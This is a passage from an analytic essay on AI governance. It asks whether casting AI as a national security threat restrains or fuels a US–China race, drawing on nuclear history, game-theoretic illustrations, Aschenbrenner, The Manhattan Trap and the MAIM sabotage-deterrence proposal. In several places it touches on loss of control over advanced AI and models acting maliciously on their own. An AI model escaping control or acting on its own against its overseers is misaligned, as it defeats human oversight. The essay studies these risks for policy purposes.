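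Hobson and Corry also doubt Sears's assumption that the logic of security holds whatever is being protected. They argue that Wæver took his model from a particular period, when the United States and others were replacing war ministries with institutions of national security. Applying it to the planet may bring in the habits of a state, including secrecy, enemies and a sovereign who decides on exceptions, when there is no world state to hold to account. They also worry about mixing risk with security. Threats are specific, but risks are everywhere, so a programme to secure humanity against all possible risks has no natural limit. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet.

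The negotiations of 1946 support them up to a point. Baruch spoke in the name of all humanity and proposed that the United States keep its bombs until the final stage, so the Soviet delegates heard a story about humanity and a story about American power in the same speech. Sears treats the two stories as rivals, but a government can use the first to advance the second, and another government that suspects this will reject good plans along with self-serving ones. The 1968 treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons is an even clearer case. It let five states keep arsenals that all the other members promised never to build. The others benefit too, since each has fewer neighbours with the bomb, but they accepted a bargain in which the powerful states did not carry the main burden.

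In a message that Belfield quotes, Sears wrote that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity and for what ends.

None of this makes the danger less real, and Hobson and Corry do not claim that it does. They offer advocates a useful way to judge proposals, by asking who gives something up first. The Acheson–Lilienthal group would have put American plants under an international authority, which is hard to call hegemony. An AI agreement under which the leading developers accept limits and inspection before anyone else would be more believable than one that mainly stops latecomers from catching up.

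### States that expect to last for ever

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov, of MGIMO University in Moscow, argue that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed, and that earlier explanations are too piecemeal. They look for the cause in how governments think about time. Modern societies assume that time will go on indefinitely, and sovereign states depend on this assumption when they sign treaties without an end date or borrow money that they will repay by borrowing again. Someone who says that humanity's time may run out is also suggesting that the system of states cannot be trusted to last.

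Officials within that system have a strong incentive to interpret the danger as one that humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov call this "eternalizing" a threat, and they find it in the 1940s debates on atomic control and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. For example, signatories to the climate convention that came out of those talks promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, in a way that would let economic development continue.

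If they are right, the familiar complaint about short political horizons is incomplete. In the earlier illustration, a longer horizon changed the politician's answer. An official who eternalizes the threat already has a very long horizon but treats the yearly chance of disaster as zero, and so sees no value in halving it, whether over four years or five hundred. Permanent institutions and long budgets would not help unless the official first believed that the state could end.

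Governments can assume that the state will endure even when they plan for disaster. US continuity planners have thought hard about the destruction of Washington, yet they still instruct agencies to carry on essential functions "under all conditions". A finance ministry that forecasts AI's effect on growth in 2050 makes the same assumption, even if another office in the same government is studying loss of control over AI.

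The argument explains why agreement is rare better than it explains why agreement sometimes happens. States assumed that they would last for ever both in 1946, when efforts to agree on international control of atomic energy failed, and in 1987, when they signed the ozone treaty, so that assumption can't explain why the outcomes differed. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could answer that the ozone treaty let states carry on much as before, whereas the authority Baruch proposed would have taken over mines and factories inside their borders. But that answer again depends on what states would have to give up, in this case sovereignty.

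Rendall's account is different. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his work on nuclear weapons, he suggests that politicians see the danger but find it easy to put off, term after term. The difference matters for policy because politicians who postpone a danger they believe in need a reason to act now, while those who have quietly assumed it away need evidence that it exists. The polls about nuclear war fit Rendall's view of the public, but it is harder to know what officials privately believed.

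### Nation and humanity in American texts on AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both stories in the 25 American texts on AI described earlier. They labeled passages using thirty labels, then counted how often each label was used and how often pairs of labels fell on the same passage. "Security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 uses, ahead of "risk" (1,135), "control" (659) and "militarization" (575).

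Passages labelled "militarization" were also labelled "adversary" 18 times but never "catastrophic". The label "catastrophic" appeared 41 times on passages labelled "control" and 19 times on those labelled "regulation". In these texts, writers associated military AI with enemies and catastrophe with governing the technology.

Three official documents show the range.

| Document | Militarization | Regulation | Adversary |
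|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the National Security Commission on AI | 10.67% | 3.34% | 5.5% |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | 1.60% | 20.32% | not given |
| Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security (2020) | 43.7% | not given | 6.21% |

The percentages are shares of all the labels in a document. "Risk" alone made up 42.24% of those in the executive order.

It is unclear which Commission report is in the table. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells date it to 2019 and list the interim report from that November, but they count 696 references to China, which would be about seven per page in a document of roughly a hundred pages. The Commission's final report, from March 2021, fits that count much better because it is more than 700 pages long. If the table used the final report, the contrast between a security commission and the White House would still hold. There would be somewhat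 less support for their more tentative idea that threat language belongs to the Trump years and risk language to the Biden years, because the final report appeared about six weeks after Biden took office.

Most of the expert texts name humanity as what needs protecting. The clearest are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. They warn of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity and call for international governance without asking for emergency powers. Even some critics who dismiss talk of extinction present humanity as at risk, though from smaller and more immediate harms. The exceptions include *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to protect the "free world" from China. The researcher Gideon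 Futerman criticised the essay on Sears's grounds.

The method exaggerates the gap between officials and experts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that dealt with AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so an official text about AI and hospitals had little chance of inclusion. The three expert statements come from one organisation whose purpose is international dialogue. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also do not report how often two people gave the same passage the same label, and disagreement over terms as close as "risk" and "threat" could change the counts considerably. Still, the sample includes a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that describes no threat, so the selection did not guarantee that every official would use the language of security.

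### When national measures protect others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's argument but think he puts too much weight on whose survival a government says it is protecting. In their view, the result depends more on how the government describes the threat and what measures it takes. For example, a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Although it acts only for its own citizens, preventing such a weapon would also protect people abroad. Every government also wants to remain the only body in its territory that can use large-scale force, so many could adopt the same policy independently.

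A measure aimed at a rival can also protect people in other countries. If the United States made its AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would be harder for criminals to steal too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see national action as a possible first step towards international agreement, because a state can set its own agencies to work much sooner than it can organise a negotiation.

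Their main precedent is biological weapons. They argue that the United States gave up its programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and that this reduced the risk of biological attack worldwide. But Britain had already proposed an international convention when President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, so the talks were not simply a consequence of the American decision. The Soviet Union then signed the convention and expanded its programme, as Belfield points out. The American decision removed one large arsenal and made a treaty much easier to reach, but whether it reduced the total risk in the 1970s and 1980s is doubtful.

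AI adds a further difficulty, because the risk of misuse depends on the least protected system. If five models could help a group make a pathogen and three of them were American, strict American safeguards would still leave two, and a determined group needs only one. The American rule would protect other countries well only if the remaining two were hard to obtain or clearly worse. Loss of control is different because the danger comes from whoever builds the most capable systems. If one country is far ahead, its domestic rules may cover most of the risk for everyone. National regulation would then do most for humanity when one country has the large lead that a race is meant to produce, provided that the country used its lead to regulate.

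Lewis-Jones reaches a similar view from studying nuclear weapons. He thinks existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, since a state cannot survive a catastrophe that ends civilisation. He prefers "common security", an idea from the Palme Commission's 1982 report on disarmament, in which a state seeks security with its adversary instead of against it. The agreement on missile defences partly achieved this for thirty years without requiring either superpower to put humanity's interests above its own, although the two continued to deter each other.

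Sears would probably answer that leaders seldom see their interest so clearly when a rival is close behind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede part of this. They expect governments that most want to beat an opponent to militarise AI and be less careful, and they even consider an attack on a rival's data centres. Whether presenting AI as a national security threat helps or harms therefore depends on whether officials fear the technology or the other country more. A speaker who wants the benefits of national security language without encouraging a race has to keep attention on the AI system itself, and the polls in the previous section suggest the public can easily be led to focus on either the technology or the rival.

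### Threats to humanity in China's official language

If the great powers have to agree, it matters how the Chinese government talks about humanity, a word it uses far more readily than the US government does. Since 2013 Xi Jinping has promoted a "community of a shared future for humankind", and in 2021 he said, "No global problem can be solved by any one country alone." In 2023 the foreign ministry set out a Global Security Initiative, its proposal for how states should deal with security together.

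Vuori studies speeches, white papers and ministry statements, and argues that talk of this kind helps China keep a consistent picture of itself as a country with its own moral values while its position among the major powers changes. He also describes macrosecuritization as a bid for major power status, which can fail if other states do not feel obliged to respond. People who speak for humanity often obscure whose claim they are making, which gives moral weight to narrower interests. Hobson and Corry have a similar worry, mainly about Western institutions.

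Chinese leaders have also used the language of survival for narrower ends. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, spoke of "existential security issues" that China faced abroad, and Xi has extended the idea to "overseas interests". Official documents list terrorism, piracy, natural disasters and epidemics as threats to these interests. Many of these dangers affect everyone, but the documents are concerned with protecting China's trade, investment and citizens.

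Both uses appear in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The Initiative presents the governance of AI as a common task that bears on the future of humanity, and it calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and attempts to obstruct other countries' development of AI, which in practice means American controls on the export of advanced chips. A reader in Washington could dismiss the passage about humanity as cover for the complaint about chips, much as Gromyko could dismiss Baruch's opening words, but the complaint does not prove that the concern for humanity is insincere. Either government's willingness to let foreigners inspect its most advanced systems would be better evidence of its sincerity.

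## How security framing can turn into a race, and when it restrains one

A government that doubts a rival's sincerity will usually want to stay ahead of it, and calling AI a security threat can make staying ahead more urgent. Security language encourages people to look for an enemy, and a rival state is easier to see as one than an AI system that nobody has built yet. The rival has a leader, an army and a record of hostile acts, and intelligence agencies already employ thousands of people to watch it.

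Losing to the rival then becomes the threat to survival. In Wæver's account, a government must deal with such a threat first, so winning takes priority over safety. A regulator would treat six months of testing before release as an ordinary precaution, but a defence planner who believes the country is in a race would see it as time given to the rival.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this last step the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept it think an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri finds the argument among officials and companies in the United States and China. Companies have a commercial reason to make it, since it spares them regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

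### The security dilemma

The security dilemma can lead two states to race even though neither wants to attack the other. Neither can be sure that the other's weapons are only for defence, so each arms itself and takes the other's arming as proof that it was right to worry.

Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, that two things determine how bad the dilemma is. One is whether attack is easier than defence, because a state that expects the first blow to be decisive cannot risk waiting. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A neighbour can ignore guns fixed to the coast, since they cannot be used to invade, but it has to worry about tanks.

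Advanced AI may be close to the worst case on both counts. Many people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, to give its first owner a decisive advantage. A general-purpose model can help design vaccines, missiles or pathogens, so observers learn little about a rival's intentions from seeing it train one.

The dilemma exists even without the language of security, but that language affects how officials interpret ambiguous evidence. If a rival builds a huge data centre, a trade ministry will probably see a competitor for customers, while a defence ministry will see a possible weapons project. Moving AI policy from the trade ministry to the defence ministry can therefore make a race more likely even if the rival has done nothing new.

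### Adding a rival to the illustration

In the earlier illustration, halving a 1% yearly chance of disaster was worth about 2% of L, the loss from the disaster, over a four-year term. Suppose the measure is now a slowdown in AI development that costs no money but adds ten percentage points to the chance that a rival takes the lead. If D is how bad the politician thinks defeat would be, his expected loss from the slowdown is 0.1 × D. He accepts it if he thinks defeat is less than about a fifth as bad as the disaster.

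| What the politician believes | Gain in safety | Cost of a stronger rival | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat is a tenth as bad as the disaster | 2.0% of L | 1.0% of L | +1.0% of L |
| Defeat is half as bad as the disaster | 2.0% of L | 5.0% of L | −3.0% of L |
| The disaster is twice as bad as he first thought, and defeat five times as bad | 3.9% of L | 5.0% of L | −1.1% of L |
| The rival will slow down too | 2.0% of L | none | +2.0% of L |

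The third row shows what can happen when the politician in the first row hears a security campaign that stresses both dangers. He now fears an AI disaster twice as much as before, yet he rejects a slowdown that he would have accepted. His choice depends on the ratio between the two fears, so it would have stayed the same if the campaign had raised both by the same factor. An advocate therefore can't tell whether a campaign is working from how alarmed people are about AI.

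A longer horizon makes the slowdown more attractive. Over fifty years it is worth about 17% of L, so a planner would accept it even if he thought defeat half as bad as the disaster. But the illustration overstates the slowdown's value, because a country that slows down alone does not make its rival's systems safer. If half the danger comes from the rival, the slowdown is worth only about 1% of L over four years, and the politician narrowly rejects it even if he thinks defeat only a tenth as bad as the disaster.

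*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a scenario in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop it instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

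The conclusion depends on treating those two outcomes as equal. Suppose China would also lose control in a tenth of cases. Holding back then brings a 2% chance of lost control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Going ahead is better only if dominance is more than about 44% as bad as the end of humanity ((10 − 2) ÷ 18). Most people who compare the two would probably put the figure lower, but a government that describes defeat as an existential threat has already put it near 100%.

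### The case for an American lead

The best-known argument for winning the race is in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of twenty to thirty years helped the American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He argues that a country with a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

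He expects China to compete seriously. It can build power stations much faster than the United States, and he wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal the most important algorithms.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would help with safety. A government might need to delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure that it can control its systems. With a two-year lead, the delay would use up a quarter of its advantage, which Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in" part of the lead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would leave it four months behind, so it would probably not dare to stop. In his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

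He considers a treaty before that point "fanciful". If both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by secretly building more. Under a treaty limiting a new and fast-moving technology, cheating would bring a huge advantage. This is a serious objection to any early agreement because it doesn't assume that either side is unusually aggressive.

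Futerman's 2024 critique of Aschenbrenner's essay, written before Futerman worked with Katzke, draws on Sears's account of national and humanity-wide security narratives. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". "Existential" appeared seven times, but only one use clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. His main complaint is that Aschenbrenner presents a race as inevitable while helping to bring it about, and dismisses a pause with almost no argument.

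The counts measure emphasis fairly well, but they leave out some of what Aschenbrenner says about danger. He mentions "self-destruction" five times in the chapter on China alone, and he warns that a narrow victory in a close race would be worthless. He and Futerman agree that a close race is the worst outcome, but they disagree about whether a government that had treated AI as a contest for survival would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down.

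Aschenbrenner's precedent for making a deal from a position of strength is the agreement that stopped most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the history fits his account poorly. By the time countries signed the treaty in 1968, the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly almost two decades earlier, and it and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts of the text. Neither rival had won, and they made the bargain because both wanted fewer nuclear states.

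### After the German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the nearest historical test of whether a government slows down after learning it is far ahead. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, but the German authorities had decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb program. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how far behind the Germans were.

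The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, the only scientist known to have resigned for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. That month Leo Szilard, who had urged the American government to start the work because of the German threat, collected about seventy signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan before giving it a chance to surrender. The petition did not reach President Truman before the attacks in August.

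By then officials had found other reasons to continue. General Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy and ran the project on that basis. If he remembered correctly, the German threat that had persuaded many of the scientists was not his main concern.

The case is an imperfect test because the United States was still at war with Japan, and a military committee had already discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible target in May 1943. Stopping in the middle of a war would have been extraordinary. After the war, the American government offered to put atomic energy under international control. It tried to use its lead to get an agreement, much as Aschenbrenner recommends, but the Soviet Union chose to catch up instead.

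A government may also fail to notice that it is ahead. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States. Officials who wait for a comfortable lead before slowing down may never believe they have one.

One episode in the project supports the view that a race leaves room for caution. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and they calculated whether it could. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. He preferred defeat by the Nazis to the risk of "drawing the final curtain on mankind", as Katzke and Futerman recall. In terms of the illustration, Compton thought D was a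 tiny fraction of L even though the enemy was Hitler. But the calculation took a few people a short time and delayed nothing, whereas an AI developer is likely to have to choose between safety and months of lost work.

### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two of the assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to develop superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race.

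If so, a rival that expects the United States to succeed soon will see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only in three cases. The rival might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but one that size would be very hard to hide, since satellites can see its data centres and power stations. Or the rival might expect to win, but then it must be so close behind that no margin for safety remains.

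Theft creates a similar dilemma. If spies can copy the American work, the rival keeps pace and the United States loses its expensive lead, but if they cannot, the rival has a stronger reason to attack. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that were falling behind regularly resorted to military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more specifically that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

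Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers, even for a country that avoids war. The first is losing control of the AI. A lead can be decisive only if AI improves extremely quickly, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, but rapid improvement also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The second is that a system able to defeat every army would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, so an American victory might not preserve the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

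They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If the rival holds back with probability p, a government gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so each government would need only slight confidence that the other will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

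The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If officials think winning the race alone is worth 8, the necessary confidence rises to one in three. At 12, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Speakers who describe victory as the salvation of the free world are in effect arguing for the 12, while those who warn that a victor might lose control of its own system are arguing for the 2. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for their low figure, but it will restrain only officials who accept those reasons.

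Their argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. They note that the dominant view in American politics favours a general lead in technology over a sprint to superintelligence. Politicians who hold this view could ignore most of the paper, since it predicts war and loss of control only when the prize is overwhelming. But this view can change quickly. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* reports that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation.

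Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, speakers would only have to persuade a government that winning the race is against its own interests, not that it should put humanity first.

### What happens to safety rules at home

A race can weaken safety rules long before anyone develops superintelligence. Abiri argues that removing rules would not bring the security benefits that supporters promise. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so Abiri considers it senseless to give up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts months. Abiri also thinks well-designed rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty.

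The security losses come at different times. In the near term, rules against cyberattacks and mass disinformation disappear. Within a few years, weaker checks on AI models and orders for synthetic DNA would help small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, competitors hurry to deploy systems they can't control.

The evidence for the early steps of Abiri's argument is mixed. Scores on tests of AI ability tend to bunch together as the best systems approach full marks, so a gap of two percent may hide a larger difference in military usefulness. Rapid catching-up supports the argument but also weakens it, because strict rules in one country do little about a similar system that appears abroad a few months later. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but government loans and subsidies also helped both companies. The point about biological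 weapons is stronger, because a country that drops its checks on dangerous models is exposed to every group that can use them, whether or not that country is ahead.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, examine risk thresholds, the engineering term for the levels of risk that governments accept. A system that exceeds its threshold needs further protection before anyone may use it. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people exposed. He thought experts should estimate the risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much of it to accept.

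Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use talk of an arms race to set looser limits for themselves, including for military systems. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of killing everyone within a year, for example, accepts a risk a thousand times higher than Starr's limit. Khlaaf and Myers West also blame safety advocates, whose warnings of extinction they consider speculative and useful to companies that want to set their own limits. This criticism is weaker, because a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. But they are right that nobody outside the companies has yet agreed on how safe AI must be.

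Starr's example also shows that a country can keep strict limits in the middle of an arms race. Nuclear power was the easier case, though, because it depended on the confidence of people living near reactors. Secret weapons work was not held to the same limits. In December 1949 the American government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, to practise detecting Soviet plants. People downwind did not learn of it for decades.

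### A prediction that helps to come true

Some people defend security framing by arguing that the security agencies will take over AI anyway. Leicht disputes this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), using "securitisation" loosely for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world. At the time, the Pentagon spent little on AI, and President Trump had presented a $500 billion private investment in data centres mainly as good for the civilian economy. Private investors were paying for progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb. Computers and the internet stayed mostly in private hands despite their great strategic value.

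Leicht thinks the prediction can nevertheless be self-fulfilling. When prominent people announce that AI will soon be a security matter, research groups and lobbyists rewrite their proposals in security language to avoid being left out. Officials then receive mostly security proposals, and people no longer debate whether AI should be treated as a security matter. The people making the prediction often gain from it. Large developers can shut out new competitors by becoming government contractors, and defence companies win business. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product will accept controls on a strategic one.

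Leicht lists five drawbacks of treating AI as a national security issue. Secrecy lets a government tell outside experts that they don't know the real capabilities, and it moves decisions away from democratic oversight. This approach is very hard to undo once contracts and budget lines exist. Unequal access to AI could provoke conflict. Government control could damage the competition and investment that put American companies ahead. And a military contest could be less safe than a commercial one, because each side would take fewer precautions.

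The difficulty of undoing the change also made nuclear budgets last, so it is a drawback only if the policy is bad. Secrecy seems the more serious worry for AI catastrophe, because a classified programme keeps out independent researchers and silences employees who might otherwise speak out.

### What security agencies can do

Security agencies also have abilities that civilian regulators lack. They know how foreign spies work, and they can vet staff and protect buildings against professional attackers. Model weights are probably the most useful thing for them to guard. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished system without the cost of training it, and can then remove its safeguards. Aschenbrenner warns about China, but he also fears that North Korea or terrorists could obtain a stolen system and use it to design biological weapons.

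Guarding model weights can also ease a race. A developer that expects to lose its lead the next time someone steals its weights has little reason to spend that lead on safety tests. If its weights are protected, it loses less by delaying six months. Guarding weights also threatens nobody, so in Jervis's terms it is closer to a defensive weapon than an offensive one.

Security agencies could also help enforce limits. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent requires secret knowledge that a consumer regulator does not have, and a government that knows what its companies are training can order one of them to stop. Some developers might obey a security agency sooner than an ordinary inspector. But an agency whose main mission is to beat a foreign rival may be reluctant to stop its own country's best project, so the power to enforce limits would be safer with officials whose careers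 do not depend on beating that rival.

Security has limits too. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. Very strict measures may drive away talented researchers, and moving all the work to one protected site gives an enemy a single target.

### Deterring a race by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most developed attempt to use security thinking against an AI race. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage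 the project before it succeeds.

A rival could sabotage an AI project in escalating stages. Its spies would first find out what the project was doing. Its hackers might then quietly corrupt the training, and if that failed, the rival could openly attack the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Each government would know that a sprint was likely to fail, so it would have less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

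Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond. They also fear that competition will make officials accept terrible risks. Some Americans said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, in effect judging defeat to be worse than annihilation. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this attitude with that of Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights, and to compete with China in ordinary economic and military uses of AI.

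In the illustration, a slowdown becomes worthwhile again if sabotage would stop the rival from taking the lead, because the ten-point loss disappears. But threats of sabotage can also start a war. If such a war would be as bad as the AI disaster, and the threats raised its chance by two percentage points over the four-year term, they would cancel the gain from the slowdown.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds real merit in mutual deterrence. States in a race usually try to slow their adversary or speed themselves up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides. It could be especially useful if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's victory was close. But the paper objects that sabotage would only delay AI, not stop it permanently, and would risk military escalation. Developers may also learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, which would leave missile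 strikes as the only threat and make the arrangement dangerously unstable.

That last objection shows that two parts of the security approach conflict, because guarding AI projects against theft also makes them harder for rivals to inspect or disrupt. A government that accepted deterrence by sabotage would have to leave its projects somewhat vulnerable on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union left themselves vulnerable by limiting missile defences. Few security officials would find that easy to defend in public.

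Deterrence also requires a line that both sides can recognise. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that the proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but there is no equally clear moment when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government might bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots, or miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm and needed no new buildings.

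If the main fear is loss of control, the strategy also targets the wrong thing. A state would sabotage a project for threatening the balance of power, however careful the developers were, and might leave alone a reckless project that seemed to give nobody an advantage. The direction test would then depend on whether the dangerous projects were also the ones rivals feared most. That is likely for superintelligence but less likely for a poorly controlled system that is merely widespread.

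The paper was last revised in April 2025. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance, so governments will face threats of sabotage whether or not they plan for them, and should adopt measures to keep those threats stable. They may well be right about how states would behave. Their argument gives governments a reason to prepare for such threats, but a weaker reason to make them the centre of a safety policy.

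### When the frame restrains a race

Keeping attention on the AI system, or on its theft, can restrain a race because it changes which measures officials choose. Officials who fear theft will guard model weights, and those who fear that a system will escape control have a reason to test it and build ways of shutting it down. A country in the lead needs these measures just as much. If officials see China as the threat, they will ask whether each test helps China. Readers can test a speech or strategy by asking whether its recommendations would still make sense if the rival state disappeared. Guarding weights against criminals and testing for loss of control would still make sense, but removing safety rules to gain speed would not.

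Security framing also restrains a race only if rivals see the same danger. In the illustration, slowing down is the better choice whatever value is assigned to defeat, as long as the other side slows too. Aschenbrenner objects that governments that understand the danger will also understand what they could gain by winning. His objection is weaker if leaders doubt that their own engineers can control superintelligence, because they would then see it as a danger to themselves. Evidence that companies cannot reliably control their present systems could therefore do more for restraint than further speeches about survival, if it reaches both governments.

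Rivals have sometimes recognised a shared danger without ending their rivalry. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, both fearing a launch that neither government had ordered, agreed to improve their safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might lead to war. The agreement limited this danger but not the arms race, and both countries went on adding warheads.

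An agreement on AI would need to do more, because the race leaves too little time for safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of forecasters proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would develop superintelligence gradually, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check such an agreement, since training the most powerful systems takes very large data centres that satellites can see, and auditors and whistleblowers could provide more evidence. They concede that checking would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. It would also be harder if security agencies on either side classified their projects before the inspectors arrived.

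## What governments have done with AI under the security label

Since 2023, the United States, Britain, China and the European Union have adopted measures relevant to dangerous AI, though no government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres. Officials justified some of these measures by national security and others by ordinary public safety, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

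### Safety inside a security memorandum

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Biden also told his staff to write a separate memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which he signed as National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024.

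In the memorandum, Biden told the agencies to adopt AI faster and to give more priority to catching foreign spies who targeted American AI companies. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. The institute had six months to seek tests of at least two models before their release. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own. The last check bears directly on loss of control, so for a time the security label covered part of the danger from AI as well as the race to develop it.

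Less than a month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style programme to build human-level AI. It asked Congress for multiyear contracting powers and money for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment the highest priority rating for scarce supplies. Neither request concerned safety. The nearest official equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI to speed up scientific research and does not aim to build human-level AI.

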